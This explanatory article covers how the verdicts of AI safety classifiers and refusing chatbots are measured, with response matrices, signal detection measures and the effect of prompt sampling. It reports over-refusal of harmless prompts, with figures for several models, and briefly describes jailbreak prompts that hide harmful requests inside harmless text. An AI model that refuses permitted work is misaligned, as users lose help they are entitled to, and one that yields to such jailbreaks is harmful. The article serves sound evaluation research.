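# Item-level statistics for AI safety classifiers and the effect of prompt sampling

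## Prompts, verdicts and the two kinds of error

AI safety classifiers are programs that label a language model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Chatbot companies use them to block requests for things like malware or weapons instructions, and also train the models themselves to refuse such requests. Researchers test both safeguards in much the same way, by assembling a set of harmful and harmless prompts and counting how often the safeguard intervenes. That count depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the safeguard. Item-level statistics use the verdict on each prompt (an "item" in educational testing) instead of the totals, so researchers can use them to estimate how much of a result comes from the prompts.

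### Three systems and their verdicts

A request classifier takes a user's prompt and returns a label. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tried several on real prompts from users of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. OpenAI's moderation tool returned a yes or no. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, returned a number between 0 and 1. To turn that number into a verdict, the researchers counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.7, the threshold recommended on Perspective's website.

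The choice of threshold matters a great deal. At 0.7, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts. Lin and colleagues also used the score to reduce their annotators' work, with a threshold of about 0.037. In a trial batch, only 1 of 48 toxic prompts scored below that threshold. But 2,931 of 7,599 prompts (39%) scored above it, although only about 7% of the traffic was toxic. Going by those counts, a filter with that threshold would block roughly a third of harmless prompts.

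The second system, a jailbreak detector, flags prompts written to get past a model's refusals. These prompts often surround a harmful request with harmless text, and a classifier that performs reasonably well on blunt requests can miss them. When Lin and colleagues trained a small language model on a mix of six older toxicity datasets, it caught 37.2% of the toxic prompts in their collection and 5.1% of the jailbreaks.

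Detectors of this kind usually produce a score, and *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to turn that score into a verdict. The operator scores a set of harmless prompts and decides what share of them it is willing to flag by mistake. The threshold is the score that only this share exceeds. With 200 harmless prompts and a limit of 5%, ten prompts score above the threshold. The detector then flags any new prompt that scores above it. The procedure uses no harmful prompts, so the operator learns only afterwards how many attacks the detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues note that a catch means the detector recognised an attack prompt, which the model might have refused anyway.

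Those refusals are the third thing to test. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes system-level defences, such as filters added around a model, from model-level defences, which training or instructions build into its behaviour. A refusing model normally returns only text, with no score or flag, so a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to decide whether the answer is a refusal. The definition of refusal can greatly affect the result. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) considers only content, so an answer that opens with an apology and then gives substantial help counts as fulfilment, and one that opens with "Sure" and gives nothing useful counts as refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has a middle category of partial refusal, for answers that decline and then help. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions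 placed before the user's message), fully refused 38% of XSTest's harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Its error rate is therefore 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count as errors, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Hits, false alarms and the response matrix

For all three systems, take "flag or refuse" as the positive response. A hit is then a harmful prompt that the system flags or refuses, and a false alarm is a harmless prompt that it flags or refuses. The two rates are

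hit rate = harmful prompts flagged or refused ÷ all harmful prompts tested

false-alarm rate = harmless prompts flagged or refused ÷ all harmless prompts tested

Machine-learning papers call the first recall or the true-positive rate (TPR), and the second the false-positive rate (FPR). TPR is calculated only over harmful prompts and FPR only over harmless ones, so neither depends on prevalence, the share of harmful prompts among all prompts. Overall accuracy does depend on prevalence. In the ToxicChat collection, where prevalence is 7.1%, a classifier that never flags anything is right 92.9% of the time but has a hit rate of zero. Measures such as d′ and AUROC, which describe how well a system tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, also require dividing the prompts into these two classes.

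The verdicts fit in a table with one row per system, one column per item, and the result in each cell. AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter from a Stanford group that works on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix and treats it as the data structure behind every AI evaluation. The invented example below has four classifiers and six prompts, and 1 means flagged.

| Classifier | P1 harmful | P2 harmful | P3 harmful | P4 harmless | P5 harmless | P6 harmless | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
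|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| Share flagging | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% | | |

Each row gives a classifier's hit rate and false-alarm rate. A and C both catch every harmful prompt, but C flags twice as many harmless ones. Each column gives only one rate, because a prompt is either harmful or harmless. The 75% for P3, which is harmful, is a hit rate, and the 75% for P4, which is harmless, is a false-alarm rate. Any statistic that needs both rates, such as d′, is therefore undefined for a single prompt.

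A matched pair avoids this problem. It is a harmful and a harmless prompt that share topic and wording as far as possible, such as Röttger and colleagues' "kill a person" and "kill a Python process". Suppose P3 and P4 are those two prompts. The pair has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 75%, so the four classifiers together flag the harmful prompt no more often than the harmless one. Only B gets both prompts right. A and C flag both, perhaps because of the verb, and D flags only the harmless one. Comparing P3 with P6 would be much less informative, since those two might differ in topic, length and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness.

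Real sets don't always fit the definition. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful contrasts. In six of its ten prompt types, each harmless prompt has its own harmful contrast, which gives 150 pairs. In the other four, which deal with discrimination and privacy, each harmful prompt is the contrast for two harmless ones, which gives 50 groups of three.

### What a column rate averages over

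The column rates in the table are averages over four classifiers. A column rate can also be an average over repeated runs of one system or over paraphrases of one request, but these averages measure different things.

Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt may draw a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Running the same prompt twenty times gives a rate for one system on one exact wording. AIMS Lab's chapter allows for this by letting a cell hold a pass rate between 0 and 1. Many researchers instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero and collect one answer per cell. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, but when they collected answers again from 16 model services, they found that a service does not reproduce its own responses exactly.

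Xie and colleagues reworded each of their 440 harmful requests in 20 ways, including questions, slang, misspellings and translations, which added 8,800 prompts. The share of versions that a model refuses measures how consistent its verdict on a request is when the phrasing changes. This share also depends on which changes are used, since a model may respond consistently to misspelled requests but not to requests in Tamil.

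Averaging over models gives something closer to the difficulty of a school exam question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 models on 5,255 items, so each of their columns shows how a large cohort fared on one prompt. A smaller case is easier to picture. AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* has verdicts on 938 prompts that a model ought to refuse, from six models of the 2023 generation. Five of the six gave an answer labelled harmful when the prompt asked for a detailed explanation of sexual fetishes; none did when it asked for a dirty joke. Replace two of the six models and the first figure could fall from 83% to 50%, with the prompt unchanged. (With so few verdicts, the rate is noisy too.)

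A refusal rate of 75% on one prompt may mean that a single model refuses it three times out of four, or that three models always refuse it and a fourth never does. In the first case, anyone who tries again will soon get an answer. In the second, whether they get an answer depends on which model they are using.

### The prompts tested and the prompts that matter

Rates along a row raise a similar problem, because they average over prompts. The prompt sample is the set of prompts tested and the procedure that selected them. The target population is the set of prompts, with their frequencies, to which the result should apply, such as next month's traffic on a coding assistant or all the prompts that people attempting misuse will type. The sample rarely matches the population, and often isn't meant to. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), for example, studies how models refuse harmless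 requests. A random draw of natural prompts yields very few such refusals, so the paper instead uses borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

What this does to a rate follows from one line of arithmetic. Divide the prompts of one class into types, let w be the share of each type and r the rate on that type. Then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ, where the shares add up to 1.

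Suppose a classifier flags 0.2% of ordinary harmless prompts and 20% of borderline harmless ones. In everyday traffic that is 95% ordinary and 5% borderline, its false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.19%. On a test set split evenly between the two, the rate is 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.1%, more than eight times as high, with the same classifier and threshold. Depending on the mix, the reported rate can be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. Even in everyday traffic, borderline prompts account for 1.00 of the 1.19 percentage points, so an error in their estimated share or rate matters far more than an error on the ordinary ones.

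XSTest's harmless prompts come in ten types of 25 each, so each type has a weight of one tenth. With the original system prompt, Llama 2's full-refusal rates range from 12%, for both figures of speech and public facts about well-known people and places, to 96%, for prompts that put an alarming phrase in a safe setting such as a video game. The unweighted average of the ten rates is 38%, the figure Röttger and colleagues report. Without the safe-setting prompts, the average would be 31.6%. If those prompts made up half the set and the other types shared the rest equally, it would be 63.8%. No user population sends the ten types in equal numbers, and Röttger and colleagues offer the set as a tool for finding particular weaknesses, for which the ten separate rates are much more useful than the average.

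Someone who knows the rate on each type in a test set and the share of each type in the target population can also use the identity to calculate the target population's overall rate, even if the test set has quite different shares. This requires the tested prompts of each type to resemble the ones that users send, which is hard to achieve with 25 handwritten questions.

### How the common test sets came about

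Six collections recur throughout the literature, and they differ most in who or what picked the prompts.

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in three of the datasets. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues summarised the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI and used the summary as a guide to write 510 harmful behaviours: 200 standard, 100 about copyright, 100 with a supporting text and 110 with an image. SORRY-Bench has 440 harmful instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. Xie and colleagues balanced the topics after finding that ten earlier datasets had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm. XSTest consists of the handwritten harmless questions and minimally edited harmful contrasts described above.

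Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench with an automated pipeline. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrote each into five meant to be harmless. They then removed those that a majority of three other models judged harmful, which left about 80,000. They also added 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything, and a hard subset of roughly 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three large, recent models had refused. The hard subset was therefore selected using refusal, the same behaviour it is meant to test.

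The other two collections come from people using chatbots. ToxicChat contains 10,166 prompts, sampled at random from two weeks of traffic on the Vicuna demo in spring 2023 and then cleaned. Of these, 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and gathered about 1.04 million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024.

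Logs of real traffic are the closest the public can get to a target population, but they have their own selection biases. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large log of chatbot use, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to post. People who want a free, anonymous chatbot are presumably not representative of all users. The logs also don't give the true prevalence of harmful content. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, and the harmful share is 10.46% if a flag from either tool is enough and 3.73% if both must agree. The makeup of a log can also change over time. The later WildChat-4.8M release has such large spikes in daily conversations that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, excludes everything from September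 2024 onwards.

Verdicts on individual prompts used to be hard to find because most papers published only totals, but more are now available. AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 270 benchmarks with 92.1 million recorded responses, including those of 81 models on 403 HarmBench items and 81 models on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms. The matrix in AIMS Lab's *XSTest* contains 36,450 responses from 81 models to all 450 prompts, collected without a system prompt.

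A 1 means different things in different files, so anyone computing rates should check its meaning first. In the XSTest matrix, a 1 means the model responded correctly, by refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, so the false-alarm rate is one minus the average of the harmless cells. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the same convention, so a 1 means a refusal on HarmBench and an answer on OR-Bench. In the Do-Not-Answer matrix, a 1 means a harmful response, but the page ranks its six models by average score under the heading of accuracy. This puts ChatGLM2 first, with harmful answers to 9.1% of the prompts, and Llama 2 last, with 0.3%. Models should refuse every prompt in that set, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, even if the scores are recoded.

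## Separating sensitivity from readiness to refuse

A classifier that flags every prompt has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. If a new version of a safeguard catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones, it may be better at telling them apart, or it may just flag more prompts overall. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, uses the two rates to calculate one number for how well a classifier tells harmful prompts from harmless ones and another for how readily it flags prompts.

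### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a score, and the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful prompts follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a higher mean, d′. The classifier flags every prompt that scores above a threshold k. A chatbot that refuses prompts doesn't output a score, but the theory treats it as if it had one.

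The false-alarm rate is then the area under the harmless curve to the right of k, and the hit rate is the area under the harmful curve to the right of k. Write Φ(x) for the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, and z for the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. This gives

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k), so z(false-alarm rate) = −k

hit rate = Φ(d′ − k), so z(hit rate) = d′ − k

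Subtracting the first z from the second leaves d′, the sensitivity. Adding them gives d′ − 2k, and minus half of that is k − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the threshold. This distance is the criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means that the classifier can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A c of 0 puts the threshold at the midpoint, and a negative c means that the classifier flags prompts more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors omit the minus sign in c, which reverses its meaning.

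Compare a lenient system with a strict one:

| System | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Strict | 97% | 30% | 1.88 | −0.52 | 2.41 | −0.68 |

The two systems' d′ values are only 0.16 apart, although subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 80 points for the lenient system and 67 for the strict one. Almost all of that 13-point gap comes from where the thresholds are. If the lenient system's operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 30% of harmless prompts, its predicted hit rate would be Φ(2.56 − 0.52) = 97.9%, about one point above the strict system's. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives a starker example from memory research, in which two people score 84% and 74% correct with exactly the same d′ of 2.0.

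The split can also change conclusions about a model upgrade. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents decline tasks they should not carry out, treats abstaining as the positive response. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d′ barely moved (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c from 0.13 to 0.47. These figures imply that the hit rate fell in both cases, from about 56% to 46% for DeepSeek and from about 71% to 66% for GPT. GPT-5.5 distinguishes the two kinds of task better than GPT-5.4, but hit rates alone would make both newer models look worse than their predecessors.

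### Rates of 0% and 100%

The formulas break down when a system makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which replaces each rate with

(count + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

where the count is the number of prompts flagged and n is the number tested in that class. Stanislaw and Todorov report that its advocates recommend applying it to every result, and that adjusting only the extreme rates may work less well. With moderate rates and samples it changes little. In an example by Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, 47 hits out of 60 and 21 false alarms out of 60 give a d′ of 1.17 without the correction and 1.15 with it.

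The correction matters much more in small samples of easy prompts. A perfect system tested on n harmful and n harmless prompts gets a corrected hit rate of (n + 0.5)/(n + 1) and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/(n + 1), and no system can do better than that.

| Prompts per class | Highest possible d′ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 |
| 20 | 3.96 |
| 50 | 4.67 |
| 100 | 5.16 |
| 1,000 | 6.58 |

Two classifiers with perfect scores can therefore differ by almost 1.8 in d′ because one was tested on 10 prompts per class and the other on 100. The correction also lowers less extreme results. Nine hits out of ten and one false alarm out of ten give a d′ of 2.19, whereas the same rates in a very large sample give 2.56. Wixted thinks that many perfect scores indicate a fault in the test, such as too few trials or too easy a task, and that it is better to improve the test than to correct the numbers.

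### ROC curves, AUROC and a fixed false-alarm rate

A classifier that returns scores has one operating point for each threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at these points. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right along the curve. A larger d′ bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0.

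AUROC is the area under this curve. Landy shows why it equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the two distributions are normal with equal spread, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.965 for the lenient system and 0.956 for the strict one.

AUROC is a sensible summary for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including rates of 50% or 80% that no chatbot company would accept, and it averages over whatever types of prompt the test set contains. An operator who can tolerate only a certain share of false alarms needs the hit rate at that share. Under the same assumptions, the hit rate is Φ(d′ + z(false-alarm rate)). For the lenient system, which has an AUROC of 0.965, the hit rate is 90% at a false-alarm rate of 10%,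 59% at 1% and 30% at 0.1%. Despite its high AUROC, the system would miss seven harmful prompts in ten at the lowest of these false-alarm rates.

Refusing models normally give just one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which is not enough to measure AUROC or the hit rate at a chosen false-alarm rate. For these models, d′ and c are the practical choice, particularly for identifying what changed after new training or instructions.

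### When harmful prompts vary more than harmless ones

All of this assumes that the two distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the second assumption particularly doubtful. In safety tests, harmful prompts range from blunt requests to carefully disguised ones, which could spread their scores more widely than those of harmless prompts. If the harmless set mixes everyday prompts with borderline ones, its scores could instead have the wider spread.

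The way to check is to plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several thresholds. If both distributions are normal, the points of this z-ROC lie on a straight line, and the slope of the line is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful scores. Equal spread gives a slope of 1. With any other slope s, the line is z(hit rate) = a + s × z(false-alarm rate), and therefore

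d′ = a − (1 − s) × z(false-alarm rate)

so d′ changes whenever the operator moves the threshold, even though the classifier's scores stay the same.

The lenient and strict systems could be a single classifier at two thresholds. A line through their operating points has a slope of 0.79, which would mean that harmful scores are about 1.26 times as spread out as harmless ones. The difference in sensitivity between 2.56 and 2.41 would then come entirely from the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same classifier would have a d′ of 2.78 and a hit rate of 68%, while the equal-variance calculation from the lenient system's rates gave 59%. Its AUROC would be 0.964, almost the same as before, so AUROC wouldn't reveal the difference.

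One operating point can't settle which account is right. It supplies two numbers, the model has two unknowns (d′ and c), and some combination of them fits any pair of rates exactly. Estimating the slope requires at least one more point. A classifier's scores supply as many as anyone wants, and with the slope in hand an analyst can replace d′ with

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

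which is 2.55 at both operating points. Wixted recommends either a measure of this kind or AUROC, which requires no particular shape for the distributions. For models that only answer yes or no, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) assigns each question an evidence score and estimates how steeply, and at what score, the model's answers change from no to yes.

Language models show unequal spread on at least one task. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions and used the probability each model gave its own answer as the score for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, and as low as 0.52. Cacioli had expected raising the temperature to move only the criterion, but it also raised AUROC. Refusals may behave differently from factual answers, but the result is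 a good reason not to assume a slope of 1.

### What system prompts change

Companies often try to make a chatbot safer by adding instructions to its system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tests whether such instructions improve sensitivity or just make models refuse more. It uses 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority: answer directly, refuse, ask for clarification, rely on evidence, follow the instruction hierarchy, distrust outside sources, offer limited safe help, or treat harmful text as material to analyse. Each family has three levels of clarity (vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for uncertain cases), with three wordings per level.

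Thirteen models received these instructions with the same user requests. The ten open-weight models answered 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests because of the cost. A small Llama model judged each response without seeing the request. Gupta and Tanwisuth then calculated d′ and c, with the log-linear correction, for every combination of model, family and clarity level.

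The choice of model had by far the largest effect on both c and d′. Average c was lowest (0.302) with system prompts telling models to refuse and highest (0.553) with those telling them to answer, a difference that had the same direction in all 13 models. Average d′ ranged from 2.25 with the evidence prompts to 2.46 with the answer prompts, but the direction of such differences varied between models. Clearer prompts lowered c from 0.506 (vague) to 0.435 (explicit) and 0.363 (with fallback), while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

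Gupta and Tanwisuth expressed these effects as partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. They repeated the analysis on two smaller selections of data.

| Data | Family, effect on d′ | Family, effect on c | Clarity, effect on d′ | Clarity, effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, all available requests | .080 | .286 | .014 | .188 |
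| 10 models, 850 requests | .063 | .360 | .002 | .260 |
| 13 models, the same 28 requests | .060 | .215 | .013 | .098 |

The averages are consistent with the table, even though the largest gap between families is similar for c (0.25) and d′ (0.21). The two gaps are not directly comparable, because c is half the sum of the two z scores, with the sign reversed, and d′ is the full difference between them. A change of 0.25 in c moves both z scores by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d′ moves each by only about 0.1. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, going from the answer prompts' c to the refusal prompts' c would raise the hit rate from 74% to 82% and the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 6.7%. Raising d′ from 2.25 to 2.46, with c constant at 0.43, would raise the hit rate from 76% to 79% and lower the false-alarm rate from 6.0% to 4.9%.

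The choice of requests is a more serious concern. Of the 600 harmful requests, 400 come from HarmBench and 200 from XSTest, while all 250 harmless ones come from XSTest and were written to look dangerous. The d′ values therefore partly reflect differences in how models respond to the two collections. Gupta and Tanwisuth used the same requests under every system prompt, so this can't by itself produce a difference between families. The analysis of 28 shared requests, all from XSTest, is also reassuring because it shows the same pattern. However, only 8 of those requests are harmful, so each accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the hit rate.

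The small samples make the ranking of models much less reliable than the comparison of system prompts. Gemini's d′ of 4.08 is the highest of the 13 models, but it comes from only 28 requests, while the best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 3.02 on 850 requests, nearly half of them from HarmBench. A model that answered each of the 28 requests once, without error, would score 3.57 after the log-linear correction. Gemini could exceed that because Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the answers under nine system prompts in each family, which raises the ceiling to about 5.2 without adding any requests. They caution against comparing absolute d′ across models.

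Another difficulty is that the analysis counts only outright refusals as positive responses. A clarifying question therefore counts as a miss if the request is harmful and as a correct answer if it is harmless. An offer of safe help, such as summarising a long book excerpt instead of reproducing it, is scored the same way. This scoring can change d′ as well as c. For example, a model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If a new instruction turns a third of the refusals in each class into clarifying questions, the refusal rates fall to 60% and 6.7%, c rises from 0 to 0.62, and d′ drops from 2.56 to 1.75, although the model still withholds help on the same requests.

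That matters because the models often asked questions. Clarification made up 47.4% of responses under the clarification prompts and 32.3% under the other families. These figures also include responses to a third benchmark, on conflicting instructions. Only the clarification and evidence prompts had a significantly lower d′ than the answer prompts, and the evidence prompts also tell models to ask questions when information is missing. The small effect of family on d′ may therefore come largely from the scoring rule. Unequal variance is a less likely explanation, because a z-ROC slope of 0.8 would account for at most 0.06 of the 0.21 gap between the answer and evidence prompts.

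The clarity result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that models refused more because more of the prompts told them to. None of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse", but in seven of the eight families at least one of the prompts with a fallback does, usually in an instruction to refuse clearly harmful requests.

Errors by the judge add some uncertainty. One human rater checked 105 responses from the three proprietary models and agreed with the automated label on 68.6%. They agreed on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 safe-help responses, and the judge had labelled six of those 27 as refusals. Even so, random labelling errors would not easily explain why c was lower under the refusal prompts than under the answer prompts in all 13 models. Operators who add such instructions should expect both more hits and more false alarms, and should test on harmless prompts before concluding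 that the model has become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Predicting one's own refusals

The same formulas can measure something different when the "signal" is a refusal rather than harm. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation and recorded what they did. A hit was a refusal that the model had predicted, and a false alarm was a predicted refusal that didn't happen. High sensitivity here means that a model predicts its own refusals well, so a model that refuses the wrong requests can still score well if it correctly predicts when it will refuse.

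Gondil used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The requests ranged over five levels of harm, from clearly safe (Level 1) to clearly harmful (Level 5), with twice as many at Level 3, "borderline", as at any other level. Overall d′ was 3.51 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.29 for Llama 3.1 405B, 3.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.40 for GPT-5.2. Llama had a much higher d′ than GPT-5.2 but was strongly biased towards predicting refusal (c = −0.86), and only 80.0% of its predictions were correct, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2. Those accuracies treat partial refusals as refusals. If only full refusals count, accuracy is 56.8% for GPT-5.2 and 79.7% for Llama.

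Gondil also grouped the requests by how often each model refused them. For requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others, d′ was 0.5 to 2.1, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 for requests it almost always refused or almost always answered. For GPT-5.2, d′ fell from 1.78 on "safe" requests (refused 0–20% of the time) to 0.51 on "leaning safe" requests (20–40%).

The d′ figures for the clear cases do not measure sensitivity. With three wordings, a request can have a refusal rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the model never refused any request in the 0–20% group. With no refusals to predict, the hit rate is 0 out of 0, which the log-linear correction turns into 0.5/1, or 50%. Since z(0.5) is 0, d′ depends on the false-alarm rate alone. GPT-5.2 predicted 96.4% of these cases correctly, so its false-alarm rate was 3.6%, which gives a d′ of −z(0.036) = 1.80, close to the published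 1.78. The size of the drop in d′ at the boundary is therefore uninformative, although accuracy also fell there, from 96.4% to 66.0% for GPT-5.2. The three wordings also explain why Gondil found almost no requests with refusal rates of 40–60%, which the paper takes as a sign that models are rarely ambivalent.

If predictions are worse near the boundary, the overall d′ depends on how many boundary requests the test contains. Suppose a model predicts refusal for 98% of the clear requests it refuses and 2% of those it answers, and for 60% and 40% on borderline ones. Let borderline requests make up the same share of refused and answered requests. The overall rates are then weighted averages:

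| Share of borderline requests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Overall d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 4.11 |
| 10% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 3.14 |
| 25% | 88.5% | 11.5% | 2.40 |
| 50% | 79.0% | 21.0% | 1.61 |
| 100% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.51 |

For each kind of request, self-prediction is the same in every row. Even a 10% share of borderline requests lowers the pooled d′ by almost one unit, and at 25% it is well below 3.21, the average of the two separate d′ values.

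The models Gondil tested differed in their share of boundary requests. GPT-5.2 had 75 out of 300 and the lowest d′, while the two Claude models had between 32 and 38. Llama had 18, but its d′ fell between those of the two Claude models, so the share of boundary requests doesn't fully explain the differences in d′. Still, GPT-5.2 may seem to lack self-knowledge partly because more of the 300 requests fell near its boundary.

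A researcher's label is a poor guide to where that boundary lies. The models refused 0.3% of the requests that Gondil had called borderline and 57% of those at Level 4, "likely harmful". Claude Sonnet 4 mispredicted 9.0% of its responses at Level 3 and 20.7% at Level 4. Gondil wrote 100 requests for Level 3 and 50 for Level 4. If Gondil had written 50 for Level 3 and 100 for Level 4, and the new requests had been similar to the old ones, Sonnet 4's overall error rate would have been about 9% instead of 7%.

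## Rates for single prompts and how to combine them

Three answers per request, as in Gondil's study, give only a coarse refusal rate. More runs give a finer and steadier one. If a system flags a prompt with probability p on every run, and the runs are independent, the observed rate over k runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ k)

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. At a true rate of 0.5, it is 0.18 for 8 runs, 0.11 for 20 and 0.05 for 100. With 8 runs, a prompt that the system flags half the time will have an observed rate of 0.75 or more about one time in seven.

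The standard error formula is misleading when every run has the same result. If a model refuses a prompt 8 times out of 8, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that refuses only 69% of the time would also refuse all 8 times in 5% of such tests. With 100 runs, a model that refuses 97% of the time would refuse every time in 5% of tests. Even at a true refusal rate of 97%, someone who sends the prompt 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one answer.

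### Telling prompts apart

Researchers often use item rates to compare prompts, for instance to find the ones that a classifier handles worst. Whether k runs are enough for that depends on how much the prompts really differ. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed rates that comes from true differences:

reliability = variance of true rates ÷ variance of observed rates

The variance of the observed rates is the variance of the true rates plus the noise, which averages p(1 − p)/k across prompts. Suppose the true rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their variance is 0.04, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. With 8 runs the reliability is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.21/8) = 0.60, and with 100 runs it is 0.95. The table also includes two sets of prompts with the same mean, one with more similar rates and one with more varied rates.

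| Runs per prompt | True rates with SD 0.1 | True rates with SD 0.2 | True rates with SD 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the number of runs. A set that mixes blunt requests with everyday questions has rates near 0 and 1, and 8 runs are plenty to rank its prompts. If a researcher keeps only the borderline prompts, the differences between their rates over 8 runs may be mostly noise, even with the same classifier. Low reliability also weakens the measured correlations between prompts.

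The true rates are unknown in practice, but two or more runs per prompt are enough to estimate the reliability. If p̂ is a prompt's observed rate over k runs, p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1) is an unbiased estimate of its noise variance. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the variance of the observed rates gives an estimate of the variance of the true rates.

Reliability also indicates how much to trust an extreme result. In the set with a standard deviation of 0.2, a prompt that the system flags in 7 of 8 runs has an observed rate of 87.5%. A better estimate of its true rate is 73%, which is the overall mean plus 0.60 times the observed rate's distance from that mean. Researchers who pick the most extreme prompts from a first round should expect them to be less extreme in a second.

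### A single run at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose its most probable next word every time, which removes most of the run-to-run noise. Even so, one run per prompt may not be enough.

Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses. With normal sampling, it starts a refusal 55% of the time for a formal request and 45% of the time for the same request in slang. At temperature zero, it always refuses the formal request and always answers the slang one. The 10-point difference becomes a 100-point difference, and no number of reruns at temperature zero will show that both rates were close to 50%.

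The verdict at temperature zero is a sample of one from all the wordings that people might use, even if it measures that one wording exactly. Measuring how much the wording matters requires testing paraphrases.

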